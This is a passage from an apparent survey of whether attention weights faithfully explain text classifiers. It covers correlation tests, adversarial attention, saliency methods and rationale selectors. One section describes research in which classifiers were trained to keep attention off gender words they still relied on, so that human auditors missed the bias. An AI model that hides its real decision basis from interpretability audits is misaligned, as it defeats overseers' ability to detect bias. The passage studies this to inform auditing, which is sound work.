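An attention sink can therefore affect the computation without making the first token a reason for the label. In a model that reads from left to right, the first position's state contains nothing about later words. If every text begins with the same marker, the marker's vector is the same for a positive beer review and a negative one. Highlighting the marker in a rationale is a false positive under the label standard, and it is misleading even when the model uses the marker as a gate.

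Excluding the first token removes the most conspicuous error but not every error. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* found that the largest weights are an imperfect guide to the direction of a head's output even when the sink is excluded. Weight can also move from one sink to another. *VisiPruner* (2025) studied a model that reads images and text, and in one example removed image tokens that acted as sinks. About 95% of their weight moved to sinks in the text, which suggests that the weight had little to do with the image tokens.

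Deliberately changing the weights can have just as little effect on a model's predictions. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the raw attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in small language models, which increased the attention on those tokens by 16 to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, and showed signs of getting worse in the larger one. Replacing such tokens did affect predictions in some of the models, so Dangal and Shakya conclude that the tokens matter because of what their states contain, not because of the weight they receive. However, they verified the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, and the predictions that failed to improve depended on tokens 40 to 90 positions away.

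## Experiments on attention as explanation, and the dispute over them

Papers on text classifiers had printed attention weights as heatmaps for years before Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the highlighted words are responsible for the output. They knew of no earlier formal test. They reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Their results mostly supported neither expectation. None of the experiments in the dispute that followed measured a false positive rate, so we can only infer what they imply about false positives.

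### Agreement with gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace's main model was a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions) with a single attention layer. For comparison, they trained an averaging model, in which each word's state depends only on that word. They used seven two-class text classification tasks, several sets of questions about a passage, and inference between pairs of sentences.

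For every test text they compared the attention weights with two other scores. One was leave-one-out. The other was the absolute value of gradient times input, computed with the attention weights held fixed. Kendall's τ measures how far two rankings agree. It is the share of word pairs that come in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that come in opposite orders, so 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. These are the average values for the two classes of each task:

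| Texts | Average length (tokens) | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging model | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| News, world or business | 36 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
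| Hospital records, diabetes or not | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| Hospital records, type of anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 |

A τ of 0.37 means that about 69% of word pairs are in the same order in both rankings. For the baseball posts, τ is 0.08, or about 54% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random rankings.

The averaging model has an advantage here that comes from the arithmetic. With the weights fixed, the gradient score of word $i$ is proportional to

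$$\left|\,\sum_t \alpha_t\;\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial e_i}\,e_i\right|$$

In the averaging model, word $i$ affects only its own state, so the sum has one term and the weight $\alpha_i$ is a factor of the score. This guarantees some agreement between the weights and the scores. In the BiLSTM, the word also affects the states at other positions, which have their own weights. Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing causes the low correlations.

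The correlation τ can't be converted into a false positive rate (FPR). A low τ does not show that the top-weighted words are wrong. If attention and gradients share the same top ten words in a 200-word text and order the other 190 at random, τ is only about 0.10, although a ten-word rationale would be identical under both. τ can also be high when the attention rationale is poor by the gradient standard. If the ten words with the most attention come last in the gradient ranking and all the other words keep their order, τ is 0.81, as high as for the averaging model on anaemia, yet a ten-word attention rationale would consist of the ten words that gradients rank least important.

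Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise to τ and that agreement may be higher among the top few words, but argue that noise should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much. Those two scores generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But gradients and leave-one-out also have errors, so when attention ranks a word differently, its ranking may be the correct one.

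### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace's other experiments kept the BiLSTM's states fixed and changed only the attention weights. First they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts, one word had a very large weight, and a reader would take that word as the reason for the decision, yet shuffling the weights barely changed the prediction.

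Then they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but give almost the same output. With $\hat{y}(\alpha)$ as the predicted probability, the search for one set of weights $\alpha'$ is

$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha',\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\hat{y}(\alpha')-\hat{y}(\alpha)|\le 0.01$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of weights that each sum to 1. It is 0 when the sets are identical and reaches its maximum, 0.69, when no word has weight in both. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to this maximum.

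One unfavourable film review contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The model puts its largest attention weight on "waste" and predicts a probability of 0.01 that the review is favourable. Adversarial weights, chosen to differ from the model's own, are mainly on "was" and give the same probability. Jain and Wallace conclude that highlighting "waste" is misleading, since "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction.

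If the BiLSTM's state at "was" also contains the information that the review is unfavourable, moving the attention weight from "waste" to "was" leaves the output unchanged. The unchanged output therefore does not make "waste" a false positive. "Was" would be a false positive in the rationale with the moved weight, but the model did not produce that rationale.

Measuring the output as a probability also makes it look steadier than it is. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a raw score of about −4.6. Lowering the score to −5.5, a change of about a fifth, lowers the probability by only about 0.006, to 0.004. The median change from shuffling this review's weights was also 0.006, so the raw score may have changed considerably. The adversarial search similarly accepts any output from 0 to 0.02 for this review.

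Texts that a model classified as describing diabetes were an exception in both experiments. Changing their attention weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words in such texts are near-certain signs of the disease. Attention may explain predictions better when the evidence is a few unmistakable words, though no one in this experiment checked which words had the high weights.

### Removing words until the decision flips

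Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked how much of the attention they had to remove before the classifier's decision changed. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran only the final layer. This tests whether a weight reflects a state's importance to the layer above, but not how that state relates to the original word.

The experiments used reviews from three websites and questions from Yahoo Answers, sorted into five or ten classes. Some models had one attention layer over all the words, while others had two, the first over words and the second over sentences. The representations that attention weighted came from a recurrent network that reads the whole text, a convolutional network that covers only two neighbours on each side, or each word alone, without its context.

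Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item, and most exceptions were near-ties in weight. This counts in favour of attention as an explanation. But in the models with attention over sentences, which usually covered ten sentences or fewer, removing the top sentence left the decision unchanged in the great majority of texts.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time, from the top of a ranking, until the decision flipped. They compared four rankings: random order, attention weight, the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and the product of that gradient and the weight. Attention usually needed fewer removals than random order. But in every model with a recurrent or convolutional network below the attention layer, texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention outnumbered texts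 where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. Flips often came very late. For some combinations of model, dataset and ranking, the median share of items removed was 100% or very close to it.

A late flip on its own says nothing about false positives. If a review has ten equally enthusiastic words and one mild complaint, all ten words may have to go before the label changes, and all ten are genuine reasons. A late flip is more informative when another ranking is much faster. Suppose a single-layer classifier labels a review favourable when its score is above zero, and these are the weights and contents:

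| Word | Weight | Content |
|---|---|---|
| it | 0.50 | 0 |
| smells | 0.22 | −1 |
| gorgeous | 0.18 | 3 |
| faint | 0.10 | −1 |

The score is 0.22, so the label is favourable. When words are removed in order of attention weight, the label flips only after "it", "smells" and "gorgeous" are gone. Ranking words by the gradient with respect to the attention weights puts "gorgeous" first, and removing that word alone flips the label. "It" and "smells" are therefore false positives in the attention ranking, and removing "smells" even raises the score.

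Serrano and Smith's results suggest that such rankings are common but don't give the number of irrelevant words. The gradient ranking is also well suited to this comparison because it identifies the items that support the current decision, while attention weights don't distinguish between classes. Serrano and Smith mention that under a looser standard, a high weight could mean influence towards any class.

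Without a mixing network, the flips came much sooner and attention did about as well as gradients, or better. The convolutional models with attention over words fell in between. These results fit the low correlations Jain and Wallace found for their BiLSTM and the higher ones for their averaging model, and they suggest that mixing states is a main cause of the problem.

### The reply of Wiegreffe and Pinter

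Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the experiments with changed weights. Their main objection is that attention weights and the rest of the model depend on each other, because the network learned its states and its weights together. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights from outside the model, separately for each text, so they never showed that any trained model would produce the adversarial weights. They had conceded that their own attention layer might be unlikely to produce them.

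Such a search is also bound to succeed, because a two-class model combines the 179 weights of an average film review into a single number, and many different sets of weights can produce the same number.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that people offer attention as *an* explanation, not the only one. If an explanation is a plausible account of a decision, a second account does not make it false, and only a study with human readers can evaluate it. They agree that requiring an explanation to be unique makes sense under a stricter definition, where it must show how the inputs led to the output.

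Whether a heatmap is unique matters less for false positives than either side's argument suggests. If a review contains "hideous" and "ugly", one heatmap can mark the first word and another the second, and neither has a false positive. A heatmap can also be the only one that produces a certain output and still have its largest weight on an uninformative word.

### Their four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them with BiLSTMs on the six datasets in the table above.

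The first test in "Attention is not not Explanation" replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones. This hardly lowered performance on the two news datasets, with F1 on the newsgroup posts falling from 0.942 to 0.934. The paper comments that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and drops both datasets. The newsgroup posts had given Jain and Wallace their lowest correlations, so the most striking evidence against attention as explanation came from a task where learned attention barely improved performance. A developer can still print a heatmap for such a classifier, but the performance of the equal-weight version suggests that the heatmap's peaks are not important to the decision.

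The second test trains the same model eight times from different random starting values to measure how much the attention weights vary without an adversary. The weights were quite stable on film-review sentences, but for records without diabetes they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights no longer look extraordinary. Wiegreffe and Pinter use this variation as a baseline for judging adversaries. It is also a reason for caution when reading a heatmap from a single training run, as were the 11 runs of Zhou and colleagues.

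Another test uses the LSTM's attention weights in a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this classifier.

The last test trains a complete adversary. Let $b$ be the ordinary model and $a$ the adversarial one. Training minimizes

$$|\hat{y}_a-\hat{y}_b| \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two sets of weights are. A single set of parameters now has to produce different weights and similar predictions for every text. The table gives the F1 scores, with $\lambda = 0.001$ for the adversary:

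| Classifier and its weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, its own weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, adversarially trained | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
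| Word by word, weights from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, weights from the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the ordinary LSTM's weights helped the simple classifier more than the weights that classifier learned itself, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights helped it less than equal weights did on both film-review datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that an ordinarily trained model learns something about the relation between words and labels that an adversary can't easily imitate.

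This supports attention under the label standard, since the words with high weights tend to be informative about the label. It does not show that the LSTM used those words. The weights might also help because the LSTM processes the whole text before setting them, so the choice of words can convey its prediction.

On full film reviews, the JSD between the adversary's attention weights and the ordinary LSTM's was 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, yet the adversary classified slightly better. Its heatmaps must highlight many words that reveal little about the label, because the simple classifier did much worse with them than with no guidance. More troubling, a model can therefore be accurate and still produce attention rationales with many false positives, without anyone altering the weights from outside. Wiegreffe and Pinter make this point more mildly, confirming that adversarial weights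 exist for LSTMs in some tasks and advising caution to anyone who looks to attention for the one faithful explanation of a decision. They also show that the text-by-text search exaggerated how freely the weights can vary, since the trained adversaries generally lost more accuracy for the same distance.

### Models trained to hide the words they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep their attention away from particular words that the task requires. Let $m_i$ be 1 if word $i$ is on the forbidden list and 0 if it isn't. They added this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

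$$R = -\lambda\,\log\Big(1-\sum_i \alpha_i m_i\Big)$$

The penalty is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 100%. The penalty does not stop the model from using those words.

In one task the classifier had to tell whether a biography was about a man or a woman, and the labels came from the pronouns alone. In another it had to tell surgeons from other physicians, in data where Pruthi and colleagues had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians so that gender became a useful clue. A third attached an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each film-review sentence. The last used reference letters for graduate school, with the student's rank and percentile at the end. For a BiLSTM, the results in per cent were:

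| Task | Forbidden words' share of the text | Attention on them, ordinary → penalized | Accuracy, ordinary → penalized | Accuracy without the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 7.6 | 96.8 → under 0.000001 | 100 → 100 | 63.3 |
| Surgeon or physician | 6.5 | 50.3 → under 0.01 | 96.4 → 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Review plus distractor | 45.5 | 77.7 → 0.07 | 76.9 → 61.0 | 49.1 |
| Reference letters | 1.6 | 4.9 → under 0.01 | 77.5 → 74.2 | 74.7 |

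The gender classifier is the clearest case because it can't be 100% accurate without the pronouns, yet it gives them practically no attention. A rationale made up of its highest-weighted words would consist almost entirely of false positives, with a false discovery rate (FDR) near 100%. In the surgeon task, the penalized model also kept its advantage over one that never saw the gender words. In the other two tasks, the BiLSTM lost much of its accuracy on the reviews with a distractor, and it did no better on the letters than a model without the ranks, so it may have stopped using the ranks. A BERT model, however, kept over 90% accuracy on the distractor task with almost no attention on the review.

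Pruthi and colleagues also found how two of the models managed this. After training, they set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because its recurrent connections had already carried the information to neighbouring states. The accuracy of a model with attention directly over the word embeddings fell to about 50%. It had made the pronouns' vectors much longer, so that even a tiny attention weight on them had a large effect. Weighting attention by vector length, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, should expose the long vectors, but not the information that a BiLSTM has moved to another word.

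The results for ordinary models, trained without a penalty, are a rarely noticed point in favour of attention. The gender BiLSTM placed 96.8% of its attention on the 7.6% of tokens that decided the label. In the planted-evidence test of Zhou and colleagues, the articles made up a similar share of the words and decided the label just as fully, but received only 8.6% of the attention. The reason for the difference is unclear. Chance in training may be part of it, since the classification figures of Pruthi and colleagues seem to come from single runs. Their ordinary BiLSTM also placed 22% of its attention on the irrelevant Wikipedia sentences, so the share of attention on irrelevant words differed greatly between tasks even within that paper.

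Three graduate students saw highlighted biographies from the surgeon classifier. With ordinary attention, they judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With penalized attention, they put the figure at 0%, although the model relied on gender as before. They also saw highlights from an adversarial model of the kind Wiegreffe and Pinter trained, which put most of its attention on a single uninformative word. They rated that model's highlights 1.00 out of 4 for trustworthiness, the penalized ones 2.67 and the ordinary ones 3.00. Although three readers are very few, the ratings suggest that people notice a false positive when it is a meaningless word but overlook a sensible one such as "medicine".

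Pruthi and colleagues conclude that nobody should use attention weights to audit a classifier for bias if its developer has a reason to mislead. The finding is less alarming when the developer is honest, because ordinary training does not penalize attention to chosen words, though it does not reward faithful attention weights either.

### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the debate was about the wrong method. They observe that most of these papers aim to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied user is a model developer, who needs faithfulness. Saliency methods are designed for this purpose. They follow the computation from the word embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle, after the states have already mixed. Critics even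 judged attention against gradients, which raises the question of why one wouldn't use gradients in the first place.

Convenience is also a weak argument for attention, because computing a gradient takes only one extra line of code and one backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova also cite a 2020 paper by Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten that uses Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection as an argument against treating attention as a causal explanation. A causal explanation requires being able to change the cause while holding everything else constant. If nobody can do this with attention weights, then attention is by definition not a causal explanation.

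These results may not extend beyond text classification. Vashishth and colleagues reported in 2019 that random attention weights do little harm in text classification but that equal weights badly damage machine translation, so attention might be a better explanation in tasks that depend on it. Even in translation, though, Ding and colleagues found the same year that saliency methods matched words with their translations better than attention did.

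Bastings and Filippova argue convincingly about what the methods set out to measure, but their argument doesn't settle which method marks fewer irrelevant words. They endorse no particular saliency method, and they note that some produce unreliable results and that deleting words creates unnatural texts. A year later, the shortcut experiments of Bastings and colleagues showed how unreliable some saliency scores are, so a developer who replaces attention with an untested score may gain nothing.

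They accept that attention may still be useful in research on how transformers work, and to users other than developers. In a 2019 study by Strout and colleagues, people completed a task faster with attention trained on human highlights than with ordinary or random attention. Such help is worth having, but attention can provide it and still produce any number of false positives under the model standard.

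### Attempts to repair attention

Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) addressed the mixing with their Diversity LSTM. As Bastings and Filippova describe the work, the team noticed that an LSTM's states are very similar to each other and added a training objective to make them more diverse. When states are similar, it matters little which of them gets the weight, so making them more diverse should make the weights matter more. Erasing the top-weighted states flipped the decision more easily than with ordinary attention.

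This is evidence of better faithfulness, because the test concerns the model's decisions rather than human opinion. But like Serrano and Smith's test, it could miss irrelevant items among the top-ranked ones, since a faster flip shows only that those items include important ones. Diverse states can also contain information from neighbouring words. In the same year, Tutek and Šnajder used a word-level objective to tie each state more closely to its own word, which is closer to what a rationale needs. Both methods require training a new classifier, so neither helps explain one already in use.

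Another approach trains attention weights to match human highlights, as in the 2025 paper on aligning attention with human rationales in hate speech detection. Because the model is trained to agree with the highlights, a high agreement score afterwards is evidence only of plausibility. The penalty of Pruthi and colleagues also steers the weights with a list of words, and it changed the BiLSTM's weights without changing which words the model relied on. A hate speech classifier could likewise learn to attend to the insult that people marked and still base its decision on a dialect word next to it.

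A useful control would be to train a copy of the model to attend to randomly chosen words. If the copy is just as accurate, the classifier can be trained to fit whatever attention target it is given, and the match between its attention and the human highlights shows little about what its predictions depend on. Only a test of the model itself, such as planting the evidence, could show whether supervision had reduced false positives.

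*Learning to Explain* (2026) leaves the classifier, BERT, unchanged and trains a second network to interpret its attention. For each token, the method takes two weights from each of the 12 heads in the last layer, the weight from the start-of-text marker to the token and the weight from the token back to the marker. The second network, which has 16 hidden units, turns these 24 weights into a score between 0 and 1. The rationale contains the tokens that score above 0.5, or the highest-scoring token if none does.

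The small network learned from highlights on two tasks and then had to explain a third. People had marked the hate speech data. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked the training texts for the other two tasks, and people marked their test texts. These are the token F1 scores against human highlights:

| Rationale | Film-review sentences | Grammatical errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
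| Random tokens | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer attention, averaged | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Best of the 12 established methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Trained on highlights | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

The gains over the best established method look large, but on grammatical errors random tokens beat all 12 established methods. The trained network's margin on that task is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval extends down to 0.389. The FPR can't be calculated from F1 without the selection rate, so the table doesn't show whether the improvement came from fewer false positives or fewer missed words.

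These results concern plausibility, and the paper includes no test of faithfulness. It argues that agreement with people is the more principled standard in high-stakes uses, given the known faults of deletion tests. However, the small network learned only from texts that BERT had classified correctly, and from highlights that leave out whatever people consider irrelevant. If BERT were relying on a header word like "Posting", this training would teach the network to ignore the attention pattern that might have revealed it. Leaving the word out would remove a false positive by the human standard, but the rationale would then miss BERT's actual reason.

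### Moving the attention of language models

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya extended the dispute to models that generate text. They reported that extra attention on function words brought no benefit in GPT-2 or two LLaMA models. A fourth model, OPT-1.3B, improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse at longer ones. They describe the net effect as about zero. A heatmap showing more attention on a word is misleading if the increase doesn't change what the model does.

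The outcome measure weakens this result. Dangal and Shakya report the effects in points of "degradation", and the formula they give for that quantity uses nothing but attention:

$$\text{degradation}(d) = \Big(1-\frac{A(d)}{A(5)}\Big)\times 100\%$$

$A(d)$ is the average attention weight from a position to the token $d$ places before it. If the intervention results use this formula, they measure how attention was distributed after the intervention, not whether predictions improved. The larger LLaMA model appeared to get worse, but that finding rests on only two random seeds.

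A separate experiment did measure behaviour. Each passage contained four invented names, and the model had to rank the right one above the other three, which a random guess would do 25% of the time. Dangal and Shakya conclude that the fall in attention over distance does not predict success. Their figures for a distance of 80 tokens don't clearly support this:

| Model | Fall in attention | Right name ranked first |
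|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| LLaMA-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |

The model that kept the most attention did best and the one that kept the least did worst, which would fit with attention mattering, but the three models also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't establish that it does. Better evidence for Dangal and Shakya's position is that each of the two larger models found the right name more often as the distance grew and the attention fell, although the spacing between the names also grew.

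Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to the intervention. Dangal and Shakya added the same constant in every layer and head of an already trained model, which had not learned to work with such attention weights. If the model had been trained with the constant, it might have used the extra attention.

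## Trained selectors: what they guarantee and how they err

A trained selector settles by design something that attention weights and saliency scores leave open, because its predictor classifies from the selected tokens and nothing else. If $s$ is the selector and $g$ the predictor, the label for a text $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = g(x_S), \qquad S = s(x)$$

Changing an unselected word can't change the label as long as the selector still picks the same tokens. But the selector reads the whole text, so changing an unselected word can still affect the label by changing which tokens are picked. The predictor may also ignore some of the tokens it receives, which makes them false positives. It must have ignored many of the look-alike articles in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues.

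Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, conclude that the selector-classifier design makes a model no easier to interpret if both networks are flexible enough. In their view, someone who accepts a rationale without knowing why the selector chose it is no better off than someone who accepts an ordinary classifier's label.

### How a selector learns

Gradients describe the effects of small changes, and there is no small change between keeping a word and dropping it. Lei and colleagues get round this with REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. The selector computes a raw score for each token and converts it into a probability $p_i$ of keeping that token. It draws a random selection, with $s_i = 1$ for a kept token and $s_i = 0$ for a dropped one. The predictor's result then determines a reward $R$, such as $\log p(y \mid x_S) - \lambda|S|$,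 and training moves each raw score in proportion to

$$R\,(s_i - p_i)$$

Every kept token gets the same reward, whether or not it helped. Suppose the predictor gives the right label a probability of 0.90 with or without "it", the selector keeps "it" half the time, and $\lambda$ is 0.02. A draw of five words that includes "it" has a reward of −0.205 and lowers the raw score of "it" by 0.103. The same draw without "it" has a reward of −0.185 and raises the score by 0.093. On average the score falls by only 0.005, while the change from a single draw is about 20 times larger, so the selector may need a great many draws to drop the irrelevant word.

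*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) reduces this noise with a third network that reads all the features. That network's log probability is also −0.105 in this example, and subtracting it from the reward roughly halves the two movements and leaves their average at −0.005.

Continuous relaxation avoids the random reward by letting choices take values between 0 and 1 during training. L2X, the method of *Learning to Explain* (the 2018 paper), adds random noise $G_i$ to the log probability of each feature and applies a softmax with a temperature $\tau$:

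$$C_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + G_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + G_j)/\tau\big)}$$

If two words have noisy scores of 1.0 and 0.8, a temperature of 1 gives them shares of 0.55 and 0.45, while L2X's temperature of 0.1 gives them 0.88 and 0.12. The lower temperature comes closer to selecting a single word, but the predictor still receives some of the lower-scoring word during training. L2X repeats the draw $k$ times and keeps each feature's largest share. Once trained, it always returns the $k$ features with the highest scores, whereas INVASE can select a different number for each input.

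Most selectors also decide on each feature independently. If "hideous" and "ugly" are interchangeable and each has a 0.5 probability of being selected, the selector takes both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. These selectors learn to avoid this only by pushing one of the probabilities towards zero. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (Peng, Fang and Li, 2023) correlates the random noise between features, so that choosing one can make another more or less likely.

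### What the length penalty does

The penalty $\lambda$ trades false positives against missed tokens. A low penalty lets in words that help by accident on the training texts, and a high one drops weak but genuine evidence. When the penalty takes effect matters too, as Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, found with a selector for tables of numbers. They raised the penalty during training according to

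$$\lambda_t = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{q}\lambda_{\max}$$

where $t$ is the current pass through the data and $T$ is the last. The final penalty is the same for every $q$, but a larger $q$ delays it. These are averages over six artificial datasets and 20 runs:

| $q$ | Share of the final penalty halfway through training | Evidence features found | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 38.3% | 5.3% |
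| 1 | 50% | 78.4% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 25% | 97.7% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 13% | 98.5% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 3% | 98.9% | 6.7% |

If the penalty is applied early, the selector discards features before the predictor has learned to use them. From $q = 2$ upwards, each small gain in recall brings more false positives, which is the usual trade-off.

Developers can't see these columns for a real classifier, so they normally choose $\lambda$ by predictive performance, which can be a poor guide. Ellinson and colleagues report that INVASE predicted best at penalties that would have made its selections worse. When they added 89 irrelevant features to one dataset, the penalty that seemed reasonable from tuning gave INVASE's selections an F1 of 0, while half that penalty gave an F1 of 100.

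### When both networks settle on a poor rationale

The selector and predictor learn together, and each adapts to the other's mistakes. Suppose a selector meant to pick out words about a beer's appearance happens to favour words about smell early in training. Ratings of smell and appearance are correlated, so the predictor learns to predict the appearance label from words about smell, and gives the right label a probability of 0.70. It has hardly ever received words about colour, so when it does, it gives the right label a probability of 0.50.

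The selector's reward, before the length penalty, is log 0.70 = −0.36 for the smell words and log 0.50 = −0.69 for the colour words, so it keeps selecting the smell words. If the predictor had been trained on the colour words, it might reach 0.95, for a reward of −0.05, but the selector never passes it those words. Yu and colleagues named this problem interlocking in 2021.

Their remedy, A2R, adds another predictor that receives the whole text, weighted by the selector's scores as in soft attention. This predictor learns about colour words even while the selector scores smell words higher. A penalty on disagreement between the two predictors helps the one that classifies from the rationale learn about colour words too. Soft weights can also be misleading, so escaping the interlock doesn't guarantee a rationale free of irrelevant words.

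Yu and colleagues introduced a complement predictor in 2019 to reduce missed tokens. It learns to classify the text from the words that the selector left out, while the selector learns to make it fail. This trains the selector to pick both "hideous" and "ugly" in a review that contains both. But selecting an irrelevant word doesn't affect the complement predictor's accuracy, so only the length penalty discourages false positives.

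FRESH, which Jain and colleagues published in 2020, avoids interlocking by training the two networks separately. An extractor first learns to select the tokens that saliency or attention scores rank highest in a trained classifier. A new predictor then learns from the extracted tokens. The predictor can't influence the selection, so the two networks can't converge on a bad selection together. But the method may inherit the errors of its scores. If attention puts a large weight on the word "it", the extractor is trained to select that word, and the new predictor receives it but can ignore it. A fixed selection rate also produces the same unavoidable false positives as any top-$k$ rule.

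### Six artificial datasets

Researchers have compared selectors mostly on six datasets of numbers, known as Syn1 to Syn6, which grew out of experiments in *Learning to Explain*. Each example has 11 independent features drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label $Y$ is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{U})$, and the datasets differ in $U$:

| Dataset | $U$ | Evidence features |
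|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | $X_1X_2$ | 2 |
| Syn2 | $X_3^2+X_4^2+X_5^2+X_6^2-4$ | 4 |
| Syn3 | $-10\sin(0.2X_7)+\lvert X_8\rvert+X_9+e^{-X_{10}}-2.4$ | 4 |
| Syn4 | Syn1 if $X_{11}<0$, otherwise Syn2 | 3 or 5 |
| Syn5 | Syn1 if $X_{11}<0$, otherwise Syn3 | 3 or 5 |
| Syn6 | Syn2 if $X_{11}<0$, otherwise Syn3 | 5 |

The evidence features are the ones in the formula that applies, plus the switch $X_{11}$ in the last three datasets. The two features of Syn1 are informative only in combination, like the "not" in "not good", so it makes sense that the benchmark counts both as evidence.

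Ellinson and colleagues ran their own method, Hide&Seek, and several others on 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples. REAL-X, from Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trains its predictor before its selector. Each cell gives recall (the true positive rate) and then the FDR, in per cent, as the median of 20 runs:

| Dataset | L2X | INVASE | REAL-X | Hide&Seek | SHAP | LIME |
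|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 30 / 70 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 9 | 100 / 0 | 64 / 36 | 19 / 81 |
| Syn2 | 75 / 25 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 100 / 0 | 95 / 5 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn3 | 43 / 57 | 91 / 0 | 82 / 1 | 99 / 0 | 92 / 8 | 96 / 4 |
| Syn4 | 44 / 65 | 90 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 99 / 4 | 72 / 38 | 54 / 51 |
| Syn5 | 53 / 57 | 83 / 1 | 88 / 9 | 97 / 3 | 74 / 38 | 50 / 54 |
| Syn6 | 53 / 47 | 90 / 9 | 91 / 4 | 98 / 4 | 72 / 28 | 51 / 49 |

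On Syn6, these figures convert to false positive rates (FPRs) of roughly 3% for Hide&Seek, 7% for INVASE, 23% for SHAP and 39% for L2X.

Selectors that choose their own number of features made far fewer errors than SHAP and LIME on the last three datasets. This is a rare direct comparison of selectors with saliency scores, but it isn't entirely fair. SHAP explained a set of decision trees and LIME a separate neural network, and either model may have used features that the formula doesn't contain. L2X, SHAP and LIME also had to return five features on Syn4 and Syn5, where half of the examples have only three evidence features, so even a perfect ranking would have had an FDR of 20%. But the fixed number explains little of SHAP's result, since its FDR on Syn4 was still 34% when it returned only three features.

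Too little training data raised L2X's false discovery rate (FDR). With a million training examples, the FDR fell from 70% to 0% on Syn1 and from 65% to 32% on Syn4.

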